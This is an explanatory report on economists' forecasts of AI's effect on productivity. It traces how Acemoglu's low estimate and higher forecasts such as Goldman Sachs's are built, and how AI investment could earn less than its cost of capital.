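# Forecasts of AI's productivity gains and the case that AI investment will fail financially

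## What do the forecasts measure, and what would financial failure mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have published many forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts for the coming decade that range from an extra 0.1% a year to an extra 30%. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025 on the chips and buildings that AI needs, with roughly double that forecast for 2026. Whether AI will make economies more productive is a separate question from whether its investors will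 earn a decent return, and the answers could differ.

In late 2026, the leading language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, write most of the code at the companies that build them. They have also proved mathematical theorems that had been unsolved for decades. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is less capable at physical work. As of May 2026, AI-driven robots still struggled to fold laundry, according to AI Frontiers.

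### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three imaginary trench-digging businesses. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob's total input is the same as Alice's and their TFP is equal. Carlos also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because of better scheduling or training, so his TFP is 50% higher than Bob's.

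The step from Alice to Bob is capital deepening: more equipment per hour worked, which raises labour productivity and leaves TFP where it was.

Statisticians do the same calculation for whole economies. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2025), the output of American private businesses outside farming grew 2.9% and their combined inputs grew 1.6%, which leaves 1.3% as TFP growth. Capital input grew 2.9% and labour input 0.7%, so capital's weight in the combined inputs must have been about 0.4. Output per unit of labour input rose 2.2%. TFP growth contributed 1.3 points of that, and capital deepening contributed the other 0.9 (0.4 times the 2.2-point gap between capital and labour growth).

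AI can raise productivity in either way. A company that buys more computing power for each employee resembles Bob, and one that reorganises its work to get more out of the same staff and software resembles Carlos. Forecasts of labour productivity include both gains, while forecasts of TFP include only the second, so two economists who agree about the technology can still publish different numbers.

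### A higher level or faster growth

Forecasts also differ in whether they give a total or a yearly rate. AI Frontiers cites the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. That is a total, and it works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year. A total gain of 15% over ten years is about 1.4 points a year. (It is slightly less than 1.5 because each year's growth builds on the last.)

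Acemoglu's 0.71% is a productivity gain over a decade, while the 18% in a scenario from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is annual growth in GDP, the total output of the economy. AI Frontiers divides 18 by 0.71 and calls the difference 25-fold, without adjusting for the different periods. With both figures expressed per year, the gap is about 250-fold, though this still compares productivity with GDP.

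What happens after the decade matters too. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and would grow by 2% a year without AI, close to the American average since 1947. It would reach 122 after ten years and 149 after twenty. Now let AI add 15% over the first decade:

| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 122 | 149 |
| AI raises the level by 15%, then growth returns to 2% | 140 | 171 |
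| AI raises the growth rate for good | 140 | 197 |

The last two paths, a one-off rise in the level of productivity and a lasting acceleration in its growth, would look the same in the figures for ten years. According to AI Frontiers, past general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions) mostly produced the one-off rise. Economists who expect a lasting acceleration usually assume that AI will automate research itself.

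### The chain of money

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by economists at the Bank of Italy, traces how the money users spend on AI passes through several companies. Users pay AI labs, the developers of large models such as OpenAI and Anthropic, either a monthly subscription or a price per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). The labs' largest costs are staff and computing power, and many labs rent their computing power from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres. The hyperscalers buy servers built around specialised chips, mostly designed by Nvidia and manufactured in Asia. A few firms dominate the hardware business and earn high margins. Some companies operate at several of these stages. Google, for example, has its own models, data centres and chips.

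Adding up every company's AI revenue overstates what end customers have spent. If a business pays $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker pays an AI lab $60 and the lab pays a hyperscaler $40, the three report $200 of revenue in total. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* removes part of this double counting, which leaves two kinds of money entering the AI industry from outside: payments by consumers and businesses for AI applications, and funding from investors, including the profits hyperscalers make in their other businesses.

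Brightman (2026) argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, written for the investment firm Research Affiliates, that AI users currently pay less than the full cost of the computing they consume. Shareholders cover the difference. A data centre can therefore look very profitable because its tenant's investors are paying the rent, so a good return at one point in the chain is weak evidence that the chain as a whole is profitable.

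### Capital expenditure, depreciation and the cost of capital

Spending on things that last more than a year, such as chips and buildings, is capital expenditure, or capex. Accountants spread this cost over the asset's expected life, subtracting part of it from profit each year as depreciation, a charge for the asset's lost value. Hyperscalers spread the cost of their servers over five or six years.

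The cost of capital is the average yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much money each group provides. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, stresses in *The Cost of Capital* that it is an opportunity cost, the return available on other investments of similar risk. On this view, the required return depends on how risky the investment is, whoever makes it. Microsoft can borrow cheaply because selling office software is a safe business, but its low borrowing rate does not make a speculative data centre less risky.

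Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips that last five years, and its cost of capital is 8%. The chips bring in $22 million a year after electricity and other running costs. Depreciation is $20 million a year, so the accounts show a profit of $2 million a year. But the return on the investment is about 3.3% a year, less than the investors could have earned elsewhere. To return 8%, the chips would have to bring in about $25 million a year after running costs. If they were useful for only three years, they would have to bring in about $39 million a year.

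Much depends on how long chips stay valuable, and the sources disagree about that. Brightman points to the rental price of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which fell from nearly $8 an hour at its 2024 peak to under $3 in late 2025 and under $1 on the open market in early 2026. On Brightman's figures, an H100 no longer earns enough by its fourth year to cover its depreciation, running costs and an 8% charge for capital, which suggests an economic life nearer three years than five. But Fortune (2026) reported from the same data that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, so someone who bought one early had recovered the money long before year four. The worry is about chips bought in 2026, whose buyers may never benefit from a shortage like that of 2024.

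Carpinelli and colleagues are less worried. They estimate that a modern rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including buildings and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, so the rack would pay for itself in about a year. This is close to a best case because it assumes that the rack is always in use and that customers pay the quoted price, although large customers negotiate their own prices.

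Chips' short lives also weaken the link between capex and capital deepening, because much of the spending only replaces old chips. Brightman calculates that if chips earn most of their return within three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that four hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026 would add to the capital stock. Computing power would still grow much faster than that figure implies, because each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity.

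AI's success can change the cost of capital. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expects a one-off rise in the level of output to raise the economy's natural interest rate temporarily, and a lasting acceleration in growth to raise it permanently. If so, the boom that optimists forecast would also raise the return that AI projects have to beat. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero models an economy in which interest rates rise during the investment surge but fall in the long run, because AI shifts income to owners of capital, who save more of it.

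### What counts as financial failure

AI investment fails financially if, as a whole and over its life, it earns less than its cost of capital. An investment can therefore make a profit and still fail. Damodaran's *Measuring Excess Returns* explains that creating value is harder than making money because it requires earning more than the same capital would have made elsewhere. The investment firm LPL Financial (2026) applies this test to hyperscalers, but makes an exception for a company with a credible path to higher returns later or a strategic reason to accept a loss now.

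That exception makes the test hard to apply. Hyperscalers do not report AI profits separately, and they invest in AI partly to protect their existing businesses. If Google's AI spending keeps search customers it would otherwise have lost, its shareholders benefit, but the benefit does not appear as AI revenue. Much of that benefit cancels out for investors as a whole, because a rival would have gained what Google lost.

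Financial failure also differs from technical failure, in which the systems do not do what their makers promised. Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that adding ever more data and chips must fail to produce human-level general intelligence, and that the data-centre bubble will therefore pop. The models' progress during 2026 makes the technical part of that argument look weaker than it did, but does much less to weaken the financial part. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, treats whether AI works and whether today's bets pay off as independent questions. The history of railways and fibre-optic cable supports this separation, since both technologies were useful but many of their investors lost money.

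Financial failure also differs from a price bubble, in which shares cost more than the companies' future profits can justify. American Affairs (2026) similarly distinguishes overinvestment by companies from overvaluation on the stock market. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. Someone who bought at that price could lose half their money even if every data centre Anthropic uses kept earning more than its cost of capital. But bubbles do affect what companies build. In Caballero's model, overoptimistic investors finance a surge of construction. If they discover their mistake late enough, prices fall but the economy keeps the larger stock of capital, and wages are higher. The surge has no lasting benefit if they discover it early. The model shows that such an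 outcome is possible in theory, but not that it is happening.

A single company can fail without AI investment failing as a whole. An AI lab could go bankrupt, for example, and a competitor could take over its customers at a profit. The investment could also fail without causing bankruptcies. Goswami argues that the hyperscalers' other businesses protect them from the danger the labs face, so they could earn poor returns on AI for years without going bankrupt. Wachter and Wachter, however, write that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

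### Four possible outcomes

Productivity gains and investor returns can each turn out high or low.

| | High investor returns | Low investor returns |
|---|---|---|
| **High productivity gains** | Businesses use AI well, and its sellers can charge for a good part of the benefit. | Competition drives prices down, and users keep nearly all of the benefit. |
| **Low productivity gains** | Customers keep paying for AI that adds little to total output, or AI sellers take revenue from other companies. | Businesses find few worthwhile uses and cut their spending before the chips have paid for themselves. |

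The productivity gain loosely limits how much AI companies can earn. In an American economy of roughly $32 trillion, a 0.7% gain is worth about $225 billion a year, and a 15% gain is worth about $4.8 trillion. The limit is loose because AI companies also sell abroad and can take revenue from older businesses.

Many of the worried economists think AI could raise productivity a lot while earning investors low returns. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, recalls that the internet was a very big technology, but its big spenders captured little of the gain. In the same conversation, the Harvard economist Jason Furman observed that customers can easily switch AI models, which makes it hard for sellers to keep prices up. Furman nonetheless owns shares in the whole world market and declines to bet on a bubble. Returns could also be low without a price war. Brightman notes that chips earn most of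 their return in about three years, while companies may take much longer to reorganise around AI, so the productivity gains could arrive after the first owners have written off the hardware.

The opposite case, low productivity with high returns, looks harder to sustain. In October 2026 the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo saw no sign yet of faster productivity growth and wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). Customers who get nothing for their money tend to stop paying, and the same economist warned that mainstream companies were already pulling back on AI spending (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*). But they might keep paying where AI helps one firm at another's expense. Two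 rivals that both buy AI to write better advertisements may end up with the same sales as before, but either would lose sales if it alone cancelled its subscription.

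## How does the best-known low forecast reach its number?

Sceptics of an AI boom often quote Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI will raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. AI Frontiers cites 0.71%, a figure from an April 2024 draft of the paper. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a Marginal Revolution blog post about that draft, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year, ten times as much, would be plausible.

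The forecast is the product of four numbers, so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate, as many economists have done. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the Penn Wharton Budget Model that reuse Acemoglu's method or some of his inputs.

### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of output that those tasks account for, multiplied by the cost saving in them:

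TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving there

In the paper's notation, d ln TFP = ∫ χ(z) π(z) dz, where χ(z) is task z's share of GDP and π(z) is the proportional saving in that task. The integral adds up the savings across all tasks, weighted by each task's share of GDP.

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can now produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources and use the freed resources for something else. For small changes, the theorem ignores knock-on effects, such as price changes and bookkeepers moving to other work. In a competitive economy, people and machines already earn about as much in one use as in another, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing. A saving of a given size has the same effect whether the software replaces bookkeepers or helps them work faster.

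The theorem shows why an impressive technology can have a modest effect on productivity across the economy. A tool that halves the cost of a task adds only about 0.5% to TFP if that task is 1% of GDP.

### Which tasks AI affects

Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up using work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They had the language model GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, an American government database of what people do in each occupation. It rated how much of each task AI could perform, in steps of 25 percentage points, taking into account software that developers might build around language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI could perform more than half of it, then weighted the occupations by their share of American wages. This gives 19.9%, which the paper rounds to 20%. The cut-off leaves out some real savings,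 because a task counts as zero if AI could do exactly half of it.

A business will automate a task only if doing so saves money. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this is true of computer vision, AI that interprets images. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, computer vision could technically do 80% of the visual tasks they examined, but only 23%, weighted by pay, were also worth automating. The main obstacle was the cost of adapting a system to each business. Acemoglu applied the 23% to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, and so concluded that AI will affect 4.6% of GDP within ten years (20% × 23%).

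This estimate is the weakest of the four inputs. Acemoglu concedes that extending it beyond vision is not an innocuous step, and explains that no equivalent estimate existed for other kinds of AI. Brookings defends the comparison by arguing that vision systems and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects. But a factory that wants cameras to spot defective parts may have to pay for a custom system, whereas an AI lab spreads the development cost of a language model across millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues write, in a passage quoted in *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*, that adoption would speed up if companies sold AI as a shared service or if costs fell rapidly.

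In the same passage, the 23% is the share that was worth automating "at today's costs", but Acemoglu uses it as the share that will be worth automating over a decade. The paper does test a faster decline in the cost of computer vision, of 10% a year, which would raise the share to about 30% and the forecast to about 0.9%. Acemoglu considers even that decline aggressive, because cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper.

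### How much AI saves

The cost saving comes from experiments that researchers published in 2023:

| Experiment | Work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short professional writing tasks with ChatGPT | 40% |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer service with an AI assistant | 14% |
| Peng and colleagues | Programming a simple web server with GitHub Copilot | 56% |

Acemoglu averaged the writing and customer-service results to get 27%. He left the programming result out of the baseline because the task was narrow and well defined, and Copilot's training had covered it thoroughly. His calculation also leaves out changes in quality, although Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT improved the writing by 18%. But the gains in all three experiments went mostly to weaker performers, and the best fifth of the customer-service staff did not improve.

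These are savings on labour, which is only part of what a task costs. In the industries where AI-exposed work takes place, labour accounts for 53.5% of costs according to American national accounts for 2018 to 2022. A 27% saving on labour is therefore a 14.4% saving overall. Multiplying the two halves of the calculation gives the forecast:

- **GDP affected:** 20% × 23% = 4.6%
- **Cost saving:** 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%
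- **TFP gain over ten years:** 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

A labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% gives the 0.71% of the draft.

The experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and GPT-4, which rated the tasks, came out in March 2023. Apart from the allowance for extra software, the forecast assumes that AI will stay at about the level of those models for the whole decade, but models have kept improving. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested 13 language models with more than 500 professionals and found that each year of progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. With newer inputs, the forecast's formula gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

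### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows what keeps the forecast low. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the others apply its formula to more extreme cases.

| Assumption | GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Include the programming experiment | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Vision costs fall 10% a year | 6% | 14.4% | about 0.9% |
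| AI removes all labour costs in the affected tasks | 4.6% | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Both of the last two | 20% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

Better AI makes little difference if businesses use it only for tasks that account for 4.6% of GDP. Even if AI did the labour in those tasks at no cost, TFP would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu similarly writes that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the result by much. To defend a much higher forecast, a critic therefore has to argue that AI will be worth using across far more of the economy. Showing that the models have improved isn't enough, though better models do make more tasks worth automating.

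### Hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A task is easy in this sense if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Examples are boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code, which either runs or crashes.

The cause of a persistent cough is hard to find because many conditions could explain it, the patient's history matters, and there is no large collection of cases with known causes. Developers can still train an AI system to imitate doctors, but without a measure of success they can't identify the best doctors to imitate. Acemoglu expects the system to end up about as good as the average doctor, which limits the saving.

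To apply the distinction, Acemoglu's research assistant sorted 500 exposed tasks by hand, and a program that learned from those choices classified the other 3,600 or so. Easy tasks made up about 73% of the total, weighted by wages. For the hard ones Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer-service experiment found, or 3.7% of total costs. Allowing for rounding, the forecast becomes:

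(3.3% × 14.4%) + (1.3% × 3.7%) ≈ 0.53%

Nobody had measured the 7%, and Acemoglu calls these assumptions speculative. The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up fairly well. Much of the most striking progress since then has been in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the adjustment has little effect on the forecast. If Acemoglu had assumed that AI saves nothing on hard tasks, the result would still have been about 0.48%.

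### From TFP to GDP

When productivity rises, investment becomes more profitable and businesses buy more equipment, so GDP grows by more than TFP. Acemoglu's benchmark is that the capital stock grows in line with output. The GDP gain is then the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. That share is 43%, so the multiplier is about 1.75:

- **Without the adjustment for hard tasks:** 0.66% × 1.75 = 1.16%
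- **With it:** 0.53% × 1.75 = 0.93%

If AI instead triggers as much investment as earlier kinds of automation did, the GDP gains are about 1.56% and 1.4%. Acemoglu does not count this extra growth as a benefit to consumers, because the additional investment uses money they would otherwise have spent.

The benchmark relies on the observation that companies using AI do not need to invest much themselves. It leaves out spending by the companies that build the models, which was easier to justify in 2024 than it is now. Spending on data centres can raise GDP during construction, even if the finished buildings make no one more productive.

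### Does the theorem break down for large changes?

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, and many people expect AI's effects to be large. Suppose AI doubles productivity in bookkeeping, which was 5% of GDP in the earlier example. Using that starting share, the theorem gives a gain of about 3.5%. The true gain depends on how businesses respond to cheaper bookkeeping. Acemoglu assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), so businesses would do somewhat more bookkeeping but spend less on it in total. Further improvements would then matter less, and the gain would be 3.0%. If bookkeeping could easily replace other tasks (an elasticity of 2), the gain would be 5%.

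So the approximation can err in either direction, but with Acemoglu's inputs the error is small. The same two elasticities give exact gains of 0.69% and 0.77%, compared with 0.66% from the formula. The approximation doesn't explain why the forecast is low, though it becomes a real problem with much larger inputs.

The theorem also assumes competitive markets. If badly run companies survive because they face little competition, AI could raise productivity further by helping better-run companies take their customers. It could also reduce the gain by strengthening existing monopolies.

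### What the calculation leaves out

A more serious objection is that the calculation leaves out two of the four ways in which Acemoglu says AI can raise productivity. It counts automating tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. It omits the creation of new tasks, which here include new products and better ways of organising a business. It also omits improvements to tasks that machines already do, because language models mostly affect other kinds of work than robots and older software do.

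Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving out new tasks, although he accepts that they were important for electricity and the internet. First, they are hard to measure. Second, the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, so he doubts that many useful new tasks will appear soon. Third, the better outcomes may need new institutions and regulation. The first reason explains why there is no estimate, but does not justify treating the effect as zero. The second is a forecast about what companies will choose to build, and the result depends on it as much as on any of the four inputs.

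Some new tasks may also do harm. Acemoglu cites a study of college students who would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but also $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platform. By his rough calculation, if AI expanded such businesses, along with cyberattacks and the defences against them, by 2% of GDP, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption even though GDP would rise.

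Acemoglu's estimate also excludes AI that speeds up research, because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article for MIT's business school, that Acemoglu thinks the estimate would rise considerably only if AI sped up research or affected a larger share of tasks.

Acemoglu nonetheless calls the 0.66% an upper bound, citing two obstacles that the calculation also omits. Few businesses were investing in AI (under 1.5% of American ones in 2019), and reorganising a company around new technology is slow and expensive. One earlier study estimated that digital technologies take 20 years or more to produce benefits. That delay is a good reason to expect a smaller gain within a decade. The adoption figure is much weaker evidence, since it dates from three years before ChatGPT. The 0.66% is a fair upper bound on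 the gains from automation and assistance using the AI of 2023, but not on AI's total effect on productivity.

### Acemoglu's view in 2026

Acemoglu stood by the forecast in a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), where the figures were still about 0.55% for TFP, 5% of tasks and 1% to 1.5% of GDP. Acemoglu did not rule out big gains from automation, but said they require machines to be much cheaper or better than people, even after counting the cost of fitting them into a business. Larger gains, in Acemoglu's view, would come from AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

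In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu puts more weight on slow adoption. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible software. Acemoglu predicts that within ten years AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely.

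Despite his low forecast, Acemoglu calls current models impressive and AI "potentially very important and transformative" in posts collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In an interview in late October 2026, according to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but maintained that businesses were still slow to use them. The early arrival of agents is a reason to raise the exposed share and the cost saving, while slow adoption is a reason to keep the 23% figure, and therefore the forecast, low.

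## Why do other forecasts come out so much higher?

Like Acemoglu, most of the economists with higher forecasts break work into tasks, so their disagreements are fairly easy to trace. They think that AI can do more tasks, that more of those tasks will be worth automating, or that each one will save more labour. Some also count new kinds of work, which Acemoglu leaves out. The biggest disagreement is over how many tasks will be worth automating, and the evidence there is thin.

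### The forecasts in one unit

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. Arnon put different inputs into Acemoglu's formula in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI lab Anthropic based its November 2025 estimate on conversations with its own model, Claude. Cunningham lists figures from four other groups: the consultancy McKinsey; the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; the economists Aghion and Bunel; and Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD.

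The last column below gives each forecast as extra labour productivity growth. Where the economists forecast only TFP, the column shows their figure multiplied by 1.5, the ratio Aghion and Bunel use, to allow for the equipment that businesses add as productivity rises. For Acemoglu, the multiplier is his own, 1.75.

| Forecast | Date | Period | Quantity forecast | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
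| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | TFP, 0.66% in total | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | September 2025 | To 2035 | TFP, 1.5% in total | 0.2 |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | To 2040 | Labour productivity, 0.1 to 0.6 points a year | 0.1–0.6 |
| OECD | Late 2024 | Ten years | TFP, 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.4–0.9 |
| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | June 2024 | To 2034 | GDP, 6.1% in total | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | June 2024 | Ten years | TFP, 0.68 points a year | 1.0 |
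| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | June 2024 | Ten years | Productivity, 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | 0.8–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | Labour productivity, about 15% in total | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Ten years | Labour productivity, 1.8 points a year | 1.8 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | First ten years | Productivity, 18% in total plus 1 point a year | 2.7 |

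Goldman Sachs appears twice because its 1.5-point forecast has no start date, and the ten years it covers begin only once about half of businesses use AI. When the bank added AI to its regular forecasts in autumn 2023, it raised its forecast of annual American growth by only 0.4 points by 2034. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* repeats that figure. The 0.4 points is a net effect. The bank expects AI itself to contribute 6.1% of GDP by 2034, but it also expects AI to draw investment away from other technologies and other productivity growth to slow.

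The highest row is closer to an illustration than a forecast. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, and they multiply the two to get the 18%. They get the additional point a year by assuming that more productive researchers and engineers will permanently speed up innovation.

Some of the forecasts also rely on others. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed 1.5 points a year in their model, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues.

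Second-hand summaries can be badly wrong. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists 0.2 to 0.4 points for Aghion and Bunel and a peak of 0.5 for Baily and colleagues, far below what they wrote. Penn Wharton's forecast is easy to misquote because Arnon gives an average of 0.15 points a year to 2035, a peak of 0.2 in 2032, and a lasting effect of less than 0.04. Apollo Academy gives the peak as 0.1 to 0.2.

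### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points

Hatzius and colleagues judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in the O\*NET database, up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building, for example, is rated 4. By this measure AI could do 25% of American work. They assumed that about 7% of workers would lose their jobs to AI and mostly find slightly less productive ones, while another 63% would keep theirs and get more done.

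The result depends heavily on the difficulty setting. If AI could only manage tasks at level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the gain would be 0.3 points a year. At level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care across all American hospitals, the gain would be 2.9 points. AI's progress since 2023 therefore supports the upper half of the range, at least as far as AI's capabilities are concerned.

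The weaker input is the productivity boost to workers who keep their jobs. Hatzius and colleagues took it from studies of companies that adopted older kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Early adopters may be unusually well run, and their gains may not carry over to other companies. Hatzius and colleagues also cited the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer as support, since annual labour productivity growth rose by about 1.5 percentage points in each.

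### Changing one input at a time

Arnon's forecast is about twice Acemoglu's, mainly because Arnon counts 40% of GDP as exposed to AI instead of Acemoglu's 20%. Both started from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do and gave each group a score: none (0), under 50% (0.25), 50% to 90% (0.5), 90% to 99% (0.75), and all of it (1).

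According to Arnon, Acemoglu read those scores as percentages. He took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half of a task, so he excluded such tasks, even though AI could do 50% to 90% of the work in them. Arnon includes these tasks and gives more weight to the ones AI could almost finish. If Arnon is right, the two forecasts differ because Acemoglu misread the scores, not because he made a different judgement, and correcting the mistake doubles his forecast.

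The table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and changes one input at a time. The 45% labour saving comes from an experiment by Merali, discussed below.

| Input | Acemoglu | Alternative | Gain over ten years | Forecast multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 40% | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 100% | 2.9% | 4.3 |
| Labour saved per task | 27% | 45% | 1.1% | 1.7 |
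| Speed of adoption | Done within ten years | Done within five | 0.66% | 1.0 |
| Added capital | Not in TFP | Grows with output | 1.16% (GDP) | 1.75 |
| All of these | | | 9.6% (TFP), 17% (GDP) | 14.5 (TFP), 25 (GDP) |

Three fairly ordinary changes to the inputs raise one of the lowest forecasts from 0.66% to 9.6%, close to Goldman Sachs's. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the fairest way to divide up the increase is with logarithms. On that basis, the share of tasks worth automating accounts for 55% of the increase, exposure for 26% and the saving per task for 19%.

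Acemoglu already assumes that businesses finish adopting AI within the decade, so faster adoption does not raise the ten-year total, while slower adoption lowers it. Arnon expects AI to follow the personal computer and the internet, which 40% to 50% of workers were using about a decade after the first mass-market products. As a result, only about half of the nearly 3% gain that Arnon forecasts for 2055 arrives by 2035.

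Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but read the research on each input differently, and their median result was ten times his. The OECD economists assumed a saving of 30% per task, close to Acemoglu's 27%, so most of the gap between their forecast and his must come from how much work AI reaches and how gains spread between industries. Cheaper legal services, for example, also lower costs for the companies that buy them. The OECD model also includes an opposing effect, in which industries that AI barely improves can grow as a share of the economy and drag down average productivity growth.

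### Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu in 2024

Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs publication, printed an interview with Acemoglu alongside a reply by Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the bank's forecast. Briggs converted the bank's 15% gain in labour productivity into a 9.2% gain in TFP and compared it with Acemoglu's 0.53%, the version adjusted for hard tasks. The gap of 8.7 points breaks down as follows:

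- **Tasks worth automating:** 4.3 points
- **Reallocated workers and new tasks:** 2.4 points
- **Larger cost savings:** 0.9 points
- **More output from workers who keep their jobs:** 0.8 points
- **Exposure:** 0.3 points

Added capital then contributes about 6 more points, bringing the GDP gain to 15%. The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the inputs change, so Briggs averaged the results from two orders.

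Briggs agreed with Acemoglu that automating many tasks is not yet cost-effective and might not be within ten years. But new technologies usually get cheaper, and a company that has built an AI application can extend it to more users at little cost. Full automation of the exposed tasks could also save several thousand dollars per worker per year, so companies have a strong incentive to achieve it. Acemoglu accepted that AI would improve and become cheaper, but doubted that more data and chips would make this happen quickly.

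The dispute is therefore partly about timing, as Acemoglu said in the interview. Briggs's breakdown compares a forecast for the next ten years with one for full adoption, whenever that comes. For the decade to 2034, Goldman Sachs forecast a GDP gain of 6.1% and Acemoglu forecast 0.9%. That gap is still large, but it is less than half as wide as the one in Briggs's breakdown.

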